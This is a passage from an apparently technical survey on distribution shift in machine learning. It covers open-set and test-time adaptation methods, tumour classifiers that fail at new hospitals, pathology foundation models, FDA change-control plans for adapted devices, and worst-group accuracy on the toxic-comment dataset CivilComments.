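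Adapting on the whole stream can make this worse. Many methods adapt a model before deployment by making the target's features as a whole match the source's. In *Your Data Is Not Perfect*, Fang, Easwaran and colleagues (2024) consider a source of cartoon cars, cats and dogs, and a target that also contains frogs. Matching the two collections forces the frogs' features to match those of cars, cats or dogs, and they warn of "catastrophic misalignment". Their method matches each target image to a single class or to similar target images, and sets a separate rejection threshold for each image.

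Test-time methods such as Tent can also make a classifier more confident in the wrong labels it gives to new classes. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) alternated whole batches of new classes with batches of known ones and found that the loss fell by an average of 0.018 on the new classes and 0.004 on the known ones. This is consistent with growing confidence in wrong labels, but it is only suggestive because the variation around both averages was much larger than the averages themselves.

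### SCONE: learning from the mixture

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, describe the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives as a mixture of three distributions:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_source + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic.

Here π_c is the share of inputs that belong to known classes but come in a new style, and π_s is the share that belong to new classes. Each input's group is unknown. In the main tests, 40% of the mixture was ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% was CIFAR-10 images with added noise, and 10% came from another dataset, such as the house numbers in SVHN.

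Their method, SCONE, trains one network as both classifier and detector, using this mixture and a set of labelled source images. The detector uses the energy score

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_j(x)),

where f_j(x) is the network's raw score for class j. With three classes, scores of 8, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −8, and three scores of −3 give about +1.9. The detector flags inputs with energy above zero. Softmax discards some of this information, since it gives three scores of −3 and three scores of 8 the same probabilities.

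Training tries to flag as much of the mixture as possible, subject to two constraints:

1. No more than about 5% of the labelled source images may have energy above a margin η, which is zero or negative.
2. The classification loss on those images must stay below a set limit.

The first constraint stops the network from flagging everything. WOODS, an earlier method, is the special case η = 0. It assumes that the mixture contains only source images and new classes, so it places the boundary very close to the source images. Noisy images of known classes then fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Training lowers all their class scores to flag them, which also makes their predicted labels less accurate.

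SCONE uses a negative margin, which pushes source images further from the boundary and tends to move similar noisy images with them. Bai and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for two classes. Let g be the difference between the two class scores. If every source image has energy below η, then

|g| > −2η − 2 log 2.

Suppose each shifted image lies within a distance δ of a source image of the same class, measured in the network's features, and g changes by at most L per unit of distance. The shifted image's g then differs by at most Lδ, so it keeps the right sign if

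η < −log 2 − Lδ/2.

With L = 4 and δ = 1, η must be below −2.69. At η = −3, source images have |g| above 4.61, so their shifted neighbours have |g| above 0.61 and get the right label. Their energy is also negative, so the detector accepts them.

The same proof implies that an image of a new class must also have negative energy if it lies within δ of a source image. The margin that prevents noisy images of cats from being rejected therefore also allows any unfamiliar animal to be accepted if the network represents it almost as a cat.

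The table shows the effect of the margin when the new classes came from SVHN. "New images accepted" is the share of SVHN images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The last column gives the share of a mixed validation set with energy above zero.

| Model | Accuracy, noisy images | Accuracy, ordinary images | New images accepted | AUROC | Mixture flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
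| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 75.05 | 94.84 | 35.59 | 90.96 | – |
| η = 0 (WOODS) | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 | 99.52 | 58.49 |
| η = −2 | 58.47 | 95.00 | 3.19 | 99.35 | 55.54 |
| η = −10 (SCONE) | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 | 97.84 | 17.30 |
| η = −50 | 84.56 | 94.83 | 19.24 | 96.25 | 16.20 |

WOODS detected house numbers very well but lost 22 points of accuracy on noisy images. SCONE was almost 10 points more accurate than the ordinary classifier and still accepted far fewer house numbers. Increasing the margin did not improve accuracy further and made detection worse.

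Bai and colleagues choose η without labels by looking for a sudden fall in the share of the mixture that the detector flags. At η = −2, the detector flagged nearly everything outside the source data, and at −10 it flagged 17.3% of the mixture. Only 10% of the mixture came from new classes, so more than two-fifths of the inputs flagged at −10 must have belonged to known classes.

When a classifier is already accurate on a new style, adding a margin can make it accept more images from new classes with almost no gain in accuracy. On images with defocus blur, the network without a margin was 94.76% accurate, about the same as on ordinary images. SCONE raised this to 94.86%, but the share of house numbers it accepted rose from 0.9% to 11.2%. On zoom blur, accuracy rose much more, from 69.2% to 90.9%, while the share of house numbers accepted rose from 0.4% to 7.7%.

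The results also depend on which new classes arrive. SCONE accepted 37.6% of the scenes in Places365, compared with 10.9% of the house numbers. The new classes in these tests came from the same dataset as those in the unlabelled mixture, so the network had already trained on similar images. *Medix* (2025) reports a harder test, with 300,000 random images as the unlabelled outliers and house numbers as the new classes at test time. WOODS accepted 69.4% of the house numbers, and the method that *Medix* proposes accepted 41.3%. SCONE learns about new classes in much the same way as WOODS, so it may have the same problem.

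### Better features, or a few labels

In *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, Wang and Li (2024) replace the energy margin with a graph that connects similar images. They train the network to give connected images similar features, then fine-tune it on the labelled source images. The detector measures an image's distance to its nearest source examples.

In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) ask people to label a small part of the mixture. For each unlabelled image, they compute how training on its predicted label would change the network, and select the images whose change differs most from the source average. An annotator gives each selected image a known class or marks it as new. They then train the classifier on the images from known classes and the detector on the new ones.

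| Method | Accuracy, noisy images (SVHN mixture) | SVHN images accepted | Accuracy, noisy images (Textures mixture) | Textures images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE | 84.69 | 10.86 | 85.56 | 37.15 |
| Graph method | 86.62 | 0.13 | 81.40 | 12.05 |
| 1,000 human labels | 88.26 | 0.12 | 90.31 | 4.91 |

The graph method accepted far fewer new-class images than SCONE on both mixtures, but lost about 4 points of accuracy on the Textures mixture. The human labels improved both measures on both mixtures. Even 100 labels were enough to beat SCONE on the Textures mixture, giving 86.6% accuracy with 22.2% of new-class images accepted.

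Most of this gain comes from having labels rather than from selecting the images carefully. With 1,000 randomly chosen images, accuracy on the Textures mixture was 89.2% and the detector accepted 9.5% of the new-class images. Careful selection matters more when new classes are rare. A random sample of 100 images would contain about 10 from new classes, while the selected 100 contained 43.

All these methods learn from a stored mixture, which becomes outdated if the stream changes. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends SCONE to shifts that develop over time.

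### Filtering what may update the model

Open-set test-time adaptation updates the model as each batch arrives, but uses a filter to limit the influence of new classes. Li and Shelhamer compared several filters:

- SAR skips images whose entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, as well as images that would cause unstable updates.
- SoTTA updates only on images for which the top class has a high probability.
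- OSTTA skips an image if the model becomes less confident about it after an update.
- UniEnt compares each image with a prototype of each known class, then divides the images into two clusters, one for known classes and one for new ones.

UniEnt also uses the images it identifies as belonging to new classes. Its loss lowers the entropy of predictions on the known group, as Tent does, and raises it on the new group. With ten classes, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 10%, so the update makes the model less confident in a label such as "truck" for an image of a house number. But if the filter wrongly puts a foggy image of a cat in the new group, the same update weakens a prediction that may have been right.

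In the main tests, each batch was half corrupted CIFAR-10 images and half equally corrupted images from SVHN or CIFAR-100. Accuracy is measured on images from the known classes, with none rejected, and AUROC measures how well the model's confidence separates known classes from new ones.

| Method | Accuracy, with SVHN | AUROC, SVHN | Accuracy, with CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
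| Unchanged | 81.74 | 77.89 | 81.74 | 77.61 |
| Tent, no filter | 85.26 | 70.02 | 87.23 | 77.02 |
| SoTTA | 86.28 | 68.13 | 86.67 | 77.65 |
| OSTTA | 85.13 | 74.48 | 86.71 | 77.61 |
| SAR | 85.46 | 80.91 | 86.77 | 80.25 |
| UniEnt | 84.64 | 87.22 | 85.61 | 81.50 |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs, no filter | 85.08 | 83.01 | 86.05 | 81.43 |

With house numbers in the stream, Tent gained 3.5 points of accuracy and lost 7.9 points of AUROC. UniEnt kept most of the accuracy gain and improved AUROC by 9.3 points over the unchanged model. SoTTA had the highest accuracy but was even worse than Tent at detecting house numbers, perhaps because its filter tends to select the house numbers that the model confidently mislabels.

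None of the filters was very accurate. UniEnt's excluded 77% of the house numbers, SoTTA's 68%, OSTTA's 53% and SAR's only 9%. But SAR had the second-best AUROC of the four, so filter accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference.

A simpler change, shown in the last row of the table, is to replace softmax with sigmoid outputs. These give each class its own probability, so all ten can be low. Li and Shelhamer retrained the network's final layer on source data to produce such outputs. This improved Tent's AUROC by 13 points in the SVHN test with almost no loss of accuracy.

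Even with a good AUROC, choosing a threshold is difficult. With its entropy threshold set to maximise the average of accuracy on known images and the rejection rate for new ones, UniEnt rejected 89.5% of the house numbers. But it correctly labelled only 65.2% of the known images, compared with 84.7% when it rejected almost nothing.

On an equal mix of corrupted ImageNet images and images from related new classes, the filters protected accuracy but did not make detection useful. Accuracy was 18.2% for the unchanged model, 5.6% for Tent, 35.5% for UniEnt and 38.3% for OSTTA, while AUROC was between 42% and 51% for all four. Tent's accuracy was only 9.6% even without new classes, in a test that never reset the model, so new classes were not the main cause of its collapse. UniEnt's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 32.4% when the share of new classes rose from 25% to 75%.

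The ranking changed again on the renditions in ImageNet-R. UniEnt had an AUROC of 39.2%, well below Tent's 51.4%, and the highest was SoTTA's 78.0%. The best filter for noisy images therefore may not be the best for new styles.

In *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025), Tent's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 69.0% as the ratio of new-class to known-class inputs rose from 0.25 to 1.75, ending below the unchanged model's 81.7%. Over the same range, the accuracy of CoTTA, a general adaptation method that trains on averaged predictions, fell only from 87.1% to 85.2%, and its AUROC rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. CoTTA wasn't designed for new classes, so stable updates may matter as much as a specialised filter.

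### Does better generalisation make detection worse?

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) argues that leading detectors improve by "(secretly) sacrificing" the ability to generalise. Li and Shelhamer conclude that current open-set methods struggle to balance accuracy on known classes with rejection of new ones. Wang and Li's comparisons include methods that did well on one task and badly on the other. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about the unlabelled mixture, accepted 0.8% of house numbers but was 37.6% accurate on noisy images. Mixup, which trains on blends of images, raised that accuracy from 75.1% to 79.2% but accepted 97.3% of house numbers.

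However, the trade-off isn't inevitable. In the same comparison, SharpDRO, a training method intended to improve robustness, raised accuracy on noisy images to 79.0% and reduced the share of house numbers accepted from 35.6% to 21.2%. It also improved detection on the other two sets of new classes.

A trade-off isn't necessary in theory either. Wang and Li analyse a toy case with labelled sketches of angels and tigers, unlabelled paintings of both, and unlabelled images of pandas, the new class. Let α be the strength of the connection between images of the same class in different styles, and β the strength of the connection between images of different classes in the same style. With the weights Wang and Li choose, the classifier labels every painted angel and tiger correctly if 9α/8 > β, and makes many errors if the inequality is reversed. The pandas generally stay far from the labelled sketches,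 so learning to ignore style need not bring new classes closer to known ones.

Several papers claim that their methods avoid the conflict. *The Best of Both Worlds* proposes treating different kinds of uncertainty separately during training, and reports the best detection of the methods it compares, with no loss of generalisation. For models that combine several types of input, *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) reports notable gains in detection and a modest gain in average accuracy.

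These replies concern training. After training, moving the threshold still reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other, as UniEnt's results show. A better model improves the available trade-offs but doesn't remove the need to choose one. Yang and colleagues define the detector's task as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", which at least makes the two aims agree. A dim photo of lasagne would then count as out-of-distribution only if the classifier failed on it.

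### How the share of new classes changes the best policy

Suppose a share q of the photographs shows something new, and the food app's classifier is 92% accurate on known dishes regardless of q. As before, an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.2. Adapting lowers the error rate on known dishes from 8% to 6% and adds a fixed loss of 12 per 1,000 photographs, the same rate as the earlier 600 per 50,000.

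A detector flags 10% of known dishes, regardless of whether their labels are right, and 60% of new ones. After adaptation without a filter, it flags 50% of the new ones. These detection rates are invented, but Tent also lowered AUROC with house numbers. The table gives the total loss per 1,000 photographs.

| Share of new classes | Overall accuracy if kept | Keep | Adapt | Reject flagged | Adapt and reject flagged | Reject all |
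|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | 80 | **72** | 92 | 86 | 200 |
| 5% | 87.4% | 126 | 119 | 113 | **112** | 200 |
| 10% | 82.8% | 172 | 166 | **135** | 139 | 200 |
| 30% | 64.4% | 356 | 354 | 220 | 244 | **200** |

Adapting alone is best when new dishes make up less than about 3.4% of photographs. Between 3.4% and 6.1%, the app should adapt and also reject photographs the detector flags. Between 6.1% and about 25%, it should reject flagged photographs without adapting, because adapting harms detection more than it helps with known dishes. Above about 25%, the detector misses so many new dishes that sending every photograph to a person costs less.

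Accuracy on known dishes is 92% in every row, so the team can't tell which policy is best from a test set containing only those dishes. They need to estimate q, for example by having annotators label a random sample of the stream with "none of these" as an option.

A filter that kept detection at 60% after adaptation would lower the cost of adapting and rejecting flagged photographs from 139 to 131 at a 10% share of new classes. That is less than the cost of rejecting them without adapting. Adapting and rejecting together would be the best policy for any share of new classes between about 3% and 26%.

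## Tumour slides from a new hospital: a background shift that costs accuracy

Laboratories stain tissue before examining it under a microscope, and the resulting colours depend on the laboratory's procedure and scanner. Neither affects whether the tissue contains cancer, so a change of hospital should be a background shift. Yet a tumour classifier can lose more than 20 points of accuracy when it is used at a new hospital, whereas a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 lost 1.8 points when it was tested on the longer reviews in IMDB.

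Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured this loss in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts. They included only datasets where the shift clearly lowered performance, and left out several where it did not, such as Amazon reviews from new product categories. The benchmark therefore shows how much a shift can lower performance, but not how often this happens.

### Five hospitals and fifty slides

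The tumour dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, comes from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches 96 pixels wide. The classifier predicts whether the central 32-pixel square of a patch contains any tumour, and the labels come from pathologists' outlines of the tumours. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so random guessing is 50% accurate.

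Three hospitals provide 302,436 patches for training. A fourth provides 34,904 for choosing settings, and a fifth provides 85,054 for the final test. The researchers chose the fifth because its patches looked the most different.

They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, in the ordinary way and with three methods that use the hospital labels to look for features or performance that hold across hospitals. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

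| Training method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |

With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 8.3 points at the fourth hospital and 22.9 at the fifth. The other three methods did slightly better than ordinary training at the fourth hospital but worse at the fifth, so a team that chose a method by its results at the fourth would have picked a worse one for the fifth.

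Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied widely between runs with identical settings. The standard deviation was 6.4 points, so if the accuracies were normally distributed, about one run in six would fall below 64% and one in six above 76%. Koh and colleagues found that results on the training data and at the fourth hospital did not reliably show which runs would do better at the fifth. A successful test at one new hospital is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier will work at the next.

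The problem persists with ordinary training. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a newly trained DenseNet-121 correctly classified 96.6% of held-out patches from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the two new hospitals.

To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. A classifier trained on more slides from that hospital would probably do better still, so the room for improvement is probably at least 12 points. The gain is uncertain, because accuracy with the extra slide had a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs.

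### How stain affects the prediction

In their derivation for text, Arora, Huang and He assumed that a model can separate semantic features from background features. In a tissue image, the two are mixed in every pixel. The darkness of a patch depends both on the cells in it and on how heavily the laboratory stained them. A classifier that has learned to call dark patches tumour will make mistakes at a laboratory that uses more stain, even though the amount of stain is unrelated to cancer.

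Suppose the classifier in the earlier model of two normal distributions uses only darkness and has a 6.8% error rate at the training hospitals. Darkening every patch by 1.7 standard deviations would raise its error rate to about 29.7%, the rate at the fifth hospital. Almost all of these errors would be false alarms, affecting 59% of normal patches. If the new laboratory instead used less stain and lightened every patch by the same amount, the error rate would be the same, but the classifier would miss 59% of tumour patches.

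The classifier may also have learned a shortcut from the training slides. Koh and colleagues balanced tumour and normal patches within each hospital, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the label. But they did not balance them within each slide, and slides with large tumours contribute more tumour patches. If those slides have an unusual tint, the tint predicts the label in the training data and, like word overlap in HANS, is no longer a background feature there.

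Some of the difference between hospitals may also be semantic. Koh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that staining is the main source of variation in these slides, but they note that patients' ages, illnesses and types of cancer can also differ between hospitals.

### Varying the colours and using unlabelled slides

The simplest remedy is colour augmentation, which requires nothing from the new hospital. Developers randomly change the colours of the training images so that the network learns to recognise tumours under many stains. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which specialised stain augmentation closed the accuracy gap on a variant of this dataset.

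A team can also use the unlabelled slides that hospitals routinely accumulate. Sagawa and colleagues added 600,030 unlabelled patches from the fifth hospital to the benchmark and compared six ways of using them. Every method also used augmentation, including random colour changes.

| Method | Training hospitals | Fifth hospital | Standard deviation at fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no augmentation | 85.8 | 70.8 | 7.2 |
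| Ordinary training with augmentation | 90.6 | 82.0 | 7.4 |
| CORAL | 90.4 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| DANN (adversarial training) | 86.9 | 68.4 | 9.2 |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3 | 67.7 | 8.2 |
| FixMatch | 91.3 | 71.0 | 4.9 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 | 1.7 |
| SwAV | 92.3 | 91.4 | 2.0 |

Augmentation alone raised accuracy by 11.2 points, about as much as Koh and colleagues gained from a labelled slide. Only Noisy Student and SwAV did better. SwAV cut the error rate from 18.0% to 8.6% and almost eliminated the gap between hospitals. Both methods made the results much more consistent between runs.

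SwAV first trains the network on the unlabelled patches to put differently altered versions of the same patch into the same cluster. Some of the alterations change the colours, so the network has to rely on other features. It then learns the task from labelled patches from the training hospitals.

Noisy Student trains a first model, uses it to label the new hospital's patches, and trains a second model on those labels. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch also train on predicted labels, but they update the labels with every batch from the start. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that these constant updates hurt generalisation, because an early mistake can affect later training.

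The failure of the four methods could easily have gone unnoticed. At the training hospitals, Pseudo-Label scored higher than ordinary training with augmentation, but it scored 14.3 points lower at the fifth hospital.

Results on the benchmark's other image classification datasets were less encouraging. On satellite images, Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%, while a model trained with the true labels for the extra images reached 58.7%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, no method improved on ordinary training. The unlabelled photographs came from different cameras than the test photographs, whereas the unlabelled tumour patches came from the test hospital.

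### Adapting while the patches arrive

TTA can do almost as well as SwAV on this dataset without first collecting unlabelled slides. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy rose from 70.3% to 89.9% when the network recomputed its normalisation statistics on each batch. A gain this large suggests that much of the lost accuracy comes from a fairly uniform change in the network's responses, which recentring can correct.

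Tent's result depended heavily on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates. Tent reached 91.4% with SGD but only 64.1% with Adam, both of which are standard optimisers.

The even mix of tumour and normal patches also makes the benchmark easier for these methods. Real slides usually contain far more normal tissue than tumour, and a slide from a healthy lymph node contains no tumour. A method that recomputes its statistics on such a slide could treat the absence of tumour as a change of stain, the same kind of error that forty photographs of pizza could cause in the food app.

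Zhang and colleagues propose using a few labelled images instead. Their method blends the source statistics with statistics from the labelled target images, choosing the blend that minimises classification loss on those images. The simplest version tunes 484 numbers in DenseNet-121, whose normalisation layers have 83,648 parameters. They report improvements over the source model with as few as one labelled image per class. The statistics stay fixed after tuning, so the prediction for a patch doesn't depend on which other patches are in its batch.

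A newer comparison, *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit from TTA. It tested 16 methods on five networks, using patches from the five Camelyon17 hospitals and a colorectal dataset. AUC, also called AUROC, here measures how well the model ranks tumour patches above normal ones. Thirteen methods changed it by 0.002 or less on average. Of the other three, recomputing statistics lowered it by 0.016, ROID by 0.039 and T3A, which updates a template for each class, by 0.134.

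The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. If a new stain darkens every patch equally, the patches keep the same ranking and AUC doesn't change, but the old threshold mislabels many of them. Correcting the shift would then raise accuracy without changing AUC. Also, three of the five networks were transformers in which adaptation could change only a small part, which reduces the average effect.

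Bahumanya and colleagues also found 54 runs in which AUC changed by less than 0.02 while calibration became clearly worse. A laboratory that used the model's confidence to decide which patches to send to a pathologist could send too few, even though the model ranked patches about as well as before. Some methods also moved the heatmaps that show clinicians which part of an image influenced the prediction.

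### Pathology foundation models still record the hospital

Developers now often start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on many tissue images for general use. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models and found that, despite their broad training, all strongly represented the medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models confused cancer types, the errors were attributable to images of other types from the same centre. Shared staining can lead a model to represent two different cancers as more similar than two examples of the same cancer from different hospitals.

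According to the summary of those results in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the medical centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy from all but one of the models. Biological features outweighed features of the centre only in Virchow2, and only slightly. The same paper describes a later study by Kömen and colleagues, which found that none of 20 foundation models was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69). Standardising the stain and then correcting the features for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance.

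A foundation model therefore doesn't remove the need to test at each hospital. It may make adaptation easier, but these robustness scores don't measure that.

### Would a detector notice the new hospital?

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that a classifier trained on a single kind of image loses much of the information that would reveal a change of domain. They give a simple linear example. Let an input be

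x = y·a + s,

where y is the class (1 or −1), a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is everything unrelated to the class. The network computes features z = Ax, and training penalises large entries in A. Since s doesn't help to predict y, the cheapest solution is for A to ignore every direction except a. If a new domain adds a change δ at right angles to a, then Aδ is close to zero and the features look the same as before.

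The researchers found a similar pattern in real networks. A network trained on six types of colorectal tissue had 2,048 features, but they varied in the equivalent of only about five independent directions. On eight such narrow datasets, the researchers tested how many familiar images the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Features | Familiar images flagged, unrelated domains | Familiar images flagged, new classes in the same domain |
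|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, with guidance from DINOv2 | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, no training on the task | 1.1% | 81.2% |

DINOv2 easily detected images from unrelated domains but was poor at detecting new classes within the same domain. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the ResNet to do its usual task and also to predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the known classes. This improved detection of both kinds of unfamiliar image.

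The unrelated domains in this test were digits, ordinary photographs and chest X-rays, which differ from tissue far more than one hospital's slides differ from another's. A detector that has trouble detecting these might well miss a new stain, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

The linear example also implies that a shift can't reduce accuracy if it leaves the features unchanged, because the classifier bases its prediction on those features. Accuracy did fall at the fifth hospital, so the features must have changed. The dangerous case is a change along *a*, the direction that separates the classes. Darker stain could give a normal patch the features of an ordinary tumour patch. The classifier would then mislabel it confidently, and the detector would not flag it.

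A detector built on a foundation model might have the opposite problem and flag nearly every patch from a new hospital. The medical centre is easy to predict from these models, which suggests that the detector could recognise the new hospital. At the original 70.3% accuracy, rejecting 1,000 patches would prevent 297 errors and discard 703 correct answers. If SwAV had first raised accuracy to 91.4%, the hospital would be just as recognisable, but rejecting the same 1,000 patches would prevent only 86 errors and discard 914 correct answers.

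### Do high stakes favour detection?

Arora, Huang and He's argument for detection in healthcare amounts to assuming a low c in the cost model, where c is the cost of having a pathologist read a patch relative to the cost of an error. But a low c favours human review at every hospital, not only at new ones. As with the ImageNet photographs, rejecting only the shifted inputs makes sense when c lies between the error rates on unshifted and shifted inputs. The table gives that range for Sagawa and colleagues' results.

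| Classifier | Error rate, training hospitals | Error rate, fifth hospital | Values of c that favour rejecting only the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 14.2% | 29.2% | 0.142 to 0.292 |
| With augmentation | 9.4% | 18.0% | 0.094 to 0.180 |
| Adapted with SwAV | 7.7% | 8.6% | 0.077 to 0.086 |

A detector of new hospitals would be useful for a wide range of c before adaptation, but that range almost disappears after SwAV. If errors are so serious that c is 0.05, pathologists should read every patch at every hospital, or at least every patch on which the model's chance of error exceeds 5%. If c is 0.2, the adapted classifier should label the patches at every hospital.

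High stakes are therefore a good reason for human review and selective prediction, but a weaker reason for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Arora, Huang and He's other argument, that a detector needs no target data and so can work from the first slide, is stronger. But a team that knows it is installing the software at a new hospital can get the same protection without a detector by sending the first slides to pathologists. A detector is more useful when the change is unannounced, for example when a laboratory switches its stain supplier.

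At c = 0.2, having pathologists read 1,000 patches costs as much as 200 errors. The classifier makes 292 errors without augmentation, so it is better to have pathologists read the patches. It makes 180 with augmentation and 86 with SwAV, so in either case it is better to rely on the classifier.

Pathologists can also spend their time labelling slides for adaptation. The slide that Koh and colleagues moved into the training set contained about 6% of the fifth hospital's patches, or roughly 5,100. If the effort of labelling one patch counts as 0.2 errors, labelling the slide counts as 1,020. With a gain of 11.9 points in accuracy, the classifier would avoid that many errors over about 8,600 further patches, and the other nine slides contain almost 80,000. The real effort is probably lower, because a pathologist outlines whole areas of tumour instead of labelling patches one at a time. If the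 hospital is already sending its first slides to pathologists, they will do much of that work anyway.

These calculations assume the pathologist is always right, and they count patches rather than patients. One false alarm in a healthy lymph node could trigger an unnecessary review, while one missed patch in a large tumour may change nothing because the classifier finds the rest of it. A hospital would need to repeat the comparison with whole slides and with separate penalties for missed cancers and false alarms.

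### An adapted model is a changed device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, and changing a device after authorisation can require a new marketing submission. This adds to the fixed cost of adaptation, k. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), describes a way to reduce that cost. A manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original submission and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one.

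The FDA recommends that a plan describe three things:

1. The modifications the manufacturer intends to make.
2. How it will develop, validate and implement them.
3. What effect they are likely to have, including their benefits and risks.

Healthcare Dive reports that, under the December 2024 version of the guidance, planned changes should be specific and verifiable. Manufacturers should say whether changes will happen automatically or manually, and whether they will be the same everywhere or vary between clinical sites. Adapting a tumour classifier to each hospital could therefore fit within a plan. However, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change outside the authorised plan can still require a new submission.

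Some forms of adaptation fit the rules more easily than others. Colour augmentation before authorisation is part of the original device, so nothing has to change for a new hospital. Adjusting the normalisation statistics with a few labelled patches produces a fixed model, which the manufacturer can test on other labelled patches before releasing it at that site. Tent is harder to accommodate because the model keeps changing as patches arrive. The guidance doesn't rule out automatic updates, but the 27-point difference between optimisers shows how much a plan would have to specify, and test results might no longer apply after a few days of updates.

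Adding a rejection filter so that authorised software can abstain, or changing the filter's threshold, also changes what the device does, so a manufacturer would have to consider whether the change needs a submission or belongs in the plan. A hospital does not have to modify the software if it has pathologists read every slide from a new scanner.

A plan is most worthwhile for a manufacturer that expects to adapt its classifier to many hospitals. Suppose preparing a plan costs as much as 20,000 errors, and adaptation lowers the error rate from 18.0% to 8.6%, as SwAV did. The plan would recover its cost after about 213,000 patches, which several hospitals could supply together. Each hospital would still need its own labelled sample, because results at the fourth hospital in WILDS predicted results at the fifth so poorly.

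## Toxic comments: a steady average that hides failing groups

A classifier can keep its average accuracy in deployment and still be wrong almost half the time on some kinds of input. One example comes from CivilComments, a dataset of comments on online articles that Koh and colleagues adapted for WILDS. The task is to decide whether a comment is toxic. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labels 92.2% of the test comments correctly, but only 56.0% in the worst of 16 groups.

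### Sixteen groups of comments

At least ten crowdworkers rated each of the 450,000 comments for toxicity, and the majority decided the label. Crowdworkers also recorded whether a comment mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The groups are based on the identities a comment mentions, not on its author's identity.

Koh and colleagues divided the comments for each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which gives the 16 groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups. Dividing by label matters because a classifier could be equally accurate on comments about two religions while flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other.

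*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* cites a gap of 34.2 points between average and worst-group accuracy, based on the 2020 preprint of WILDS. A later version of the WILDS paper reports 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% worst-group accuracy, a gap of 36.2 points.

The average barely reflects such a failure. If the worst group makes up 2% of comments, its errors add only 0.9 percentage points to the overall error rate. On a site where that group made up 30% of comments, the same classifier's overall accuracy would be about 82%.

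Unlike the tumour slides, the test comments come from the same source as the training comments. Koh and colleagues divided the articles at random between training and test sets, so the test comments as a whole resemble the training ones. A team that compared average accuracy on the two sets would see almost no drop.

### How an identity term becomes a sign of toxicity

Suppose 30% of the training comments that mention a certain religion are toxic, because abusive commenters often target it, compared with 10% of other comments. Before any other words are counted, the odds of toxicity are 3 to 7 with the mention and 1 to 9 without it. If the other words in a blunt but harmless comment are three times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, its odds become 9 to 7 with the mention (a probability of 56%) and 3 to 9 without it (25%). With a 50% threshold, the classifier flags the comment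 only if it names the religion.

Ordinary training encourages this because the mention of an identity helps to predict the label on average. Classifiers misinterpret some wording and use the mention to compensate, though it would not help a model that understood every comment perfectly. For the same reason, a classifier can miss abuse directed at an identity that appears mostly in harmless training comments.

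The mention is a spurious cue, like the shared words in HANS. Arora, Huang and He say such groups show more background shift, but, as with HANS, the cue doesn't fit their definition of a background feature. So even a classifier that had learned the training distribution perfectly could change its confidence when a comment names a religion.

### Higher accuracy overall, lower accuracy on half the comments

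Across many datasets, models with higher source accuracy also tend to have higher target accuracy. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and it seems to justify choosing whichever model does best on source data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that the pattern often results from averaging over very different examples.

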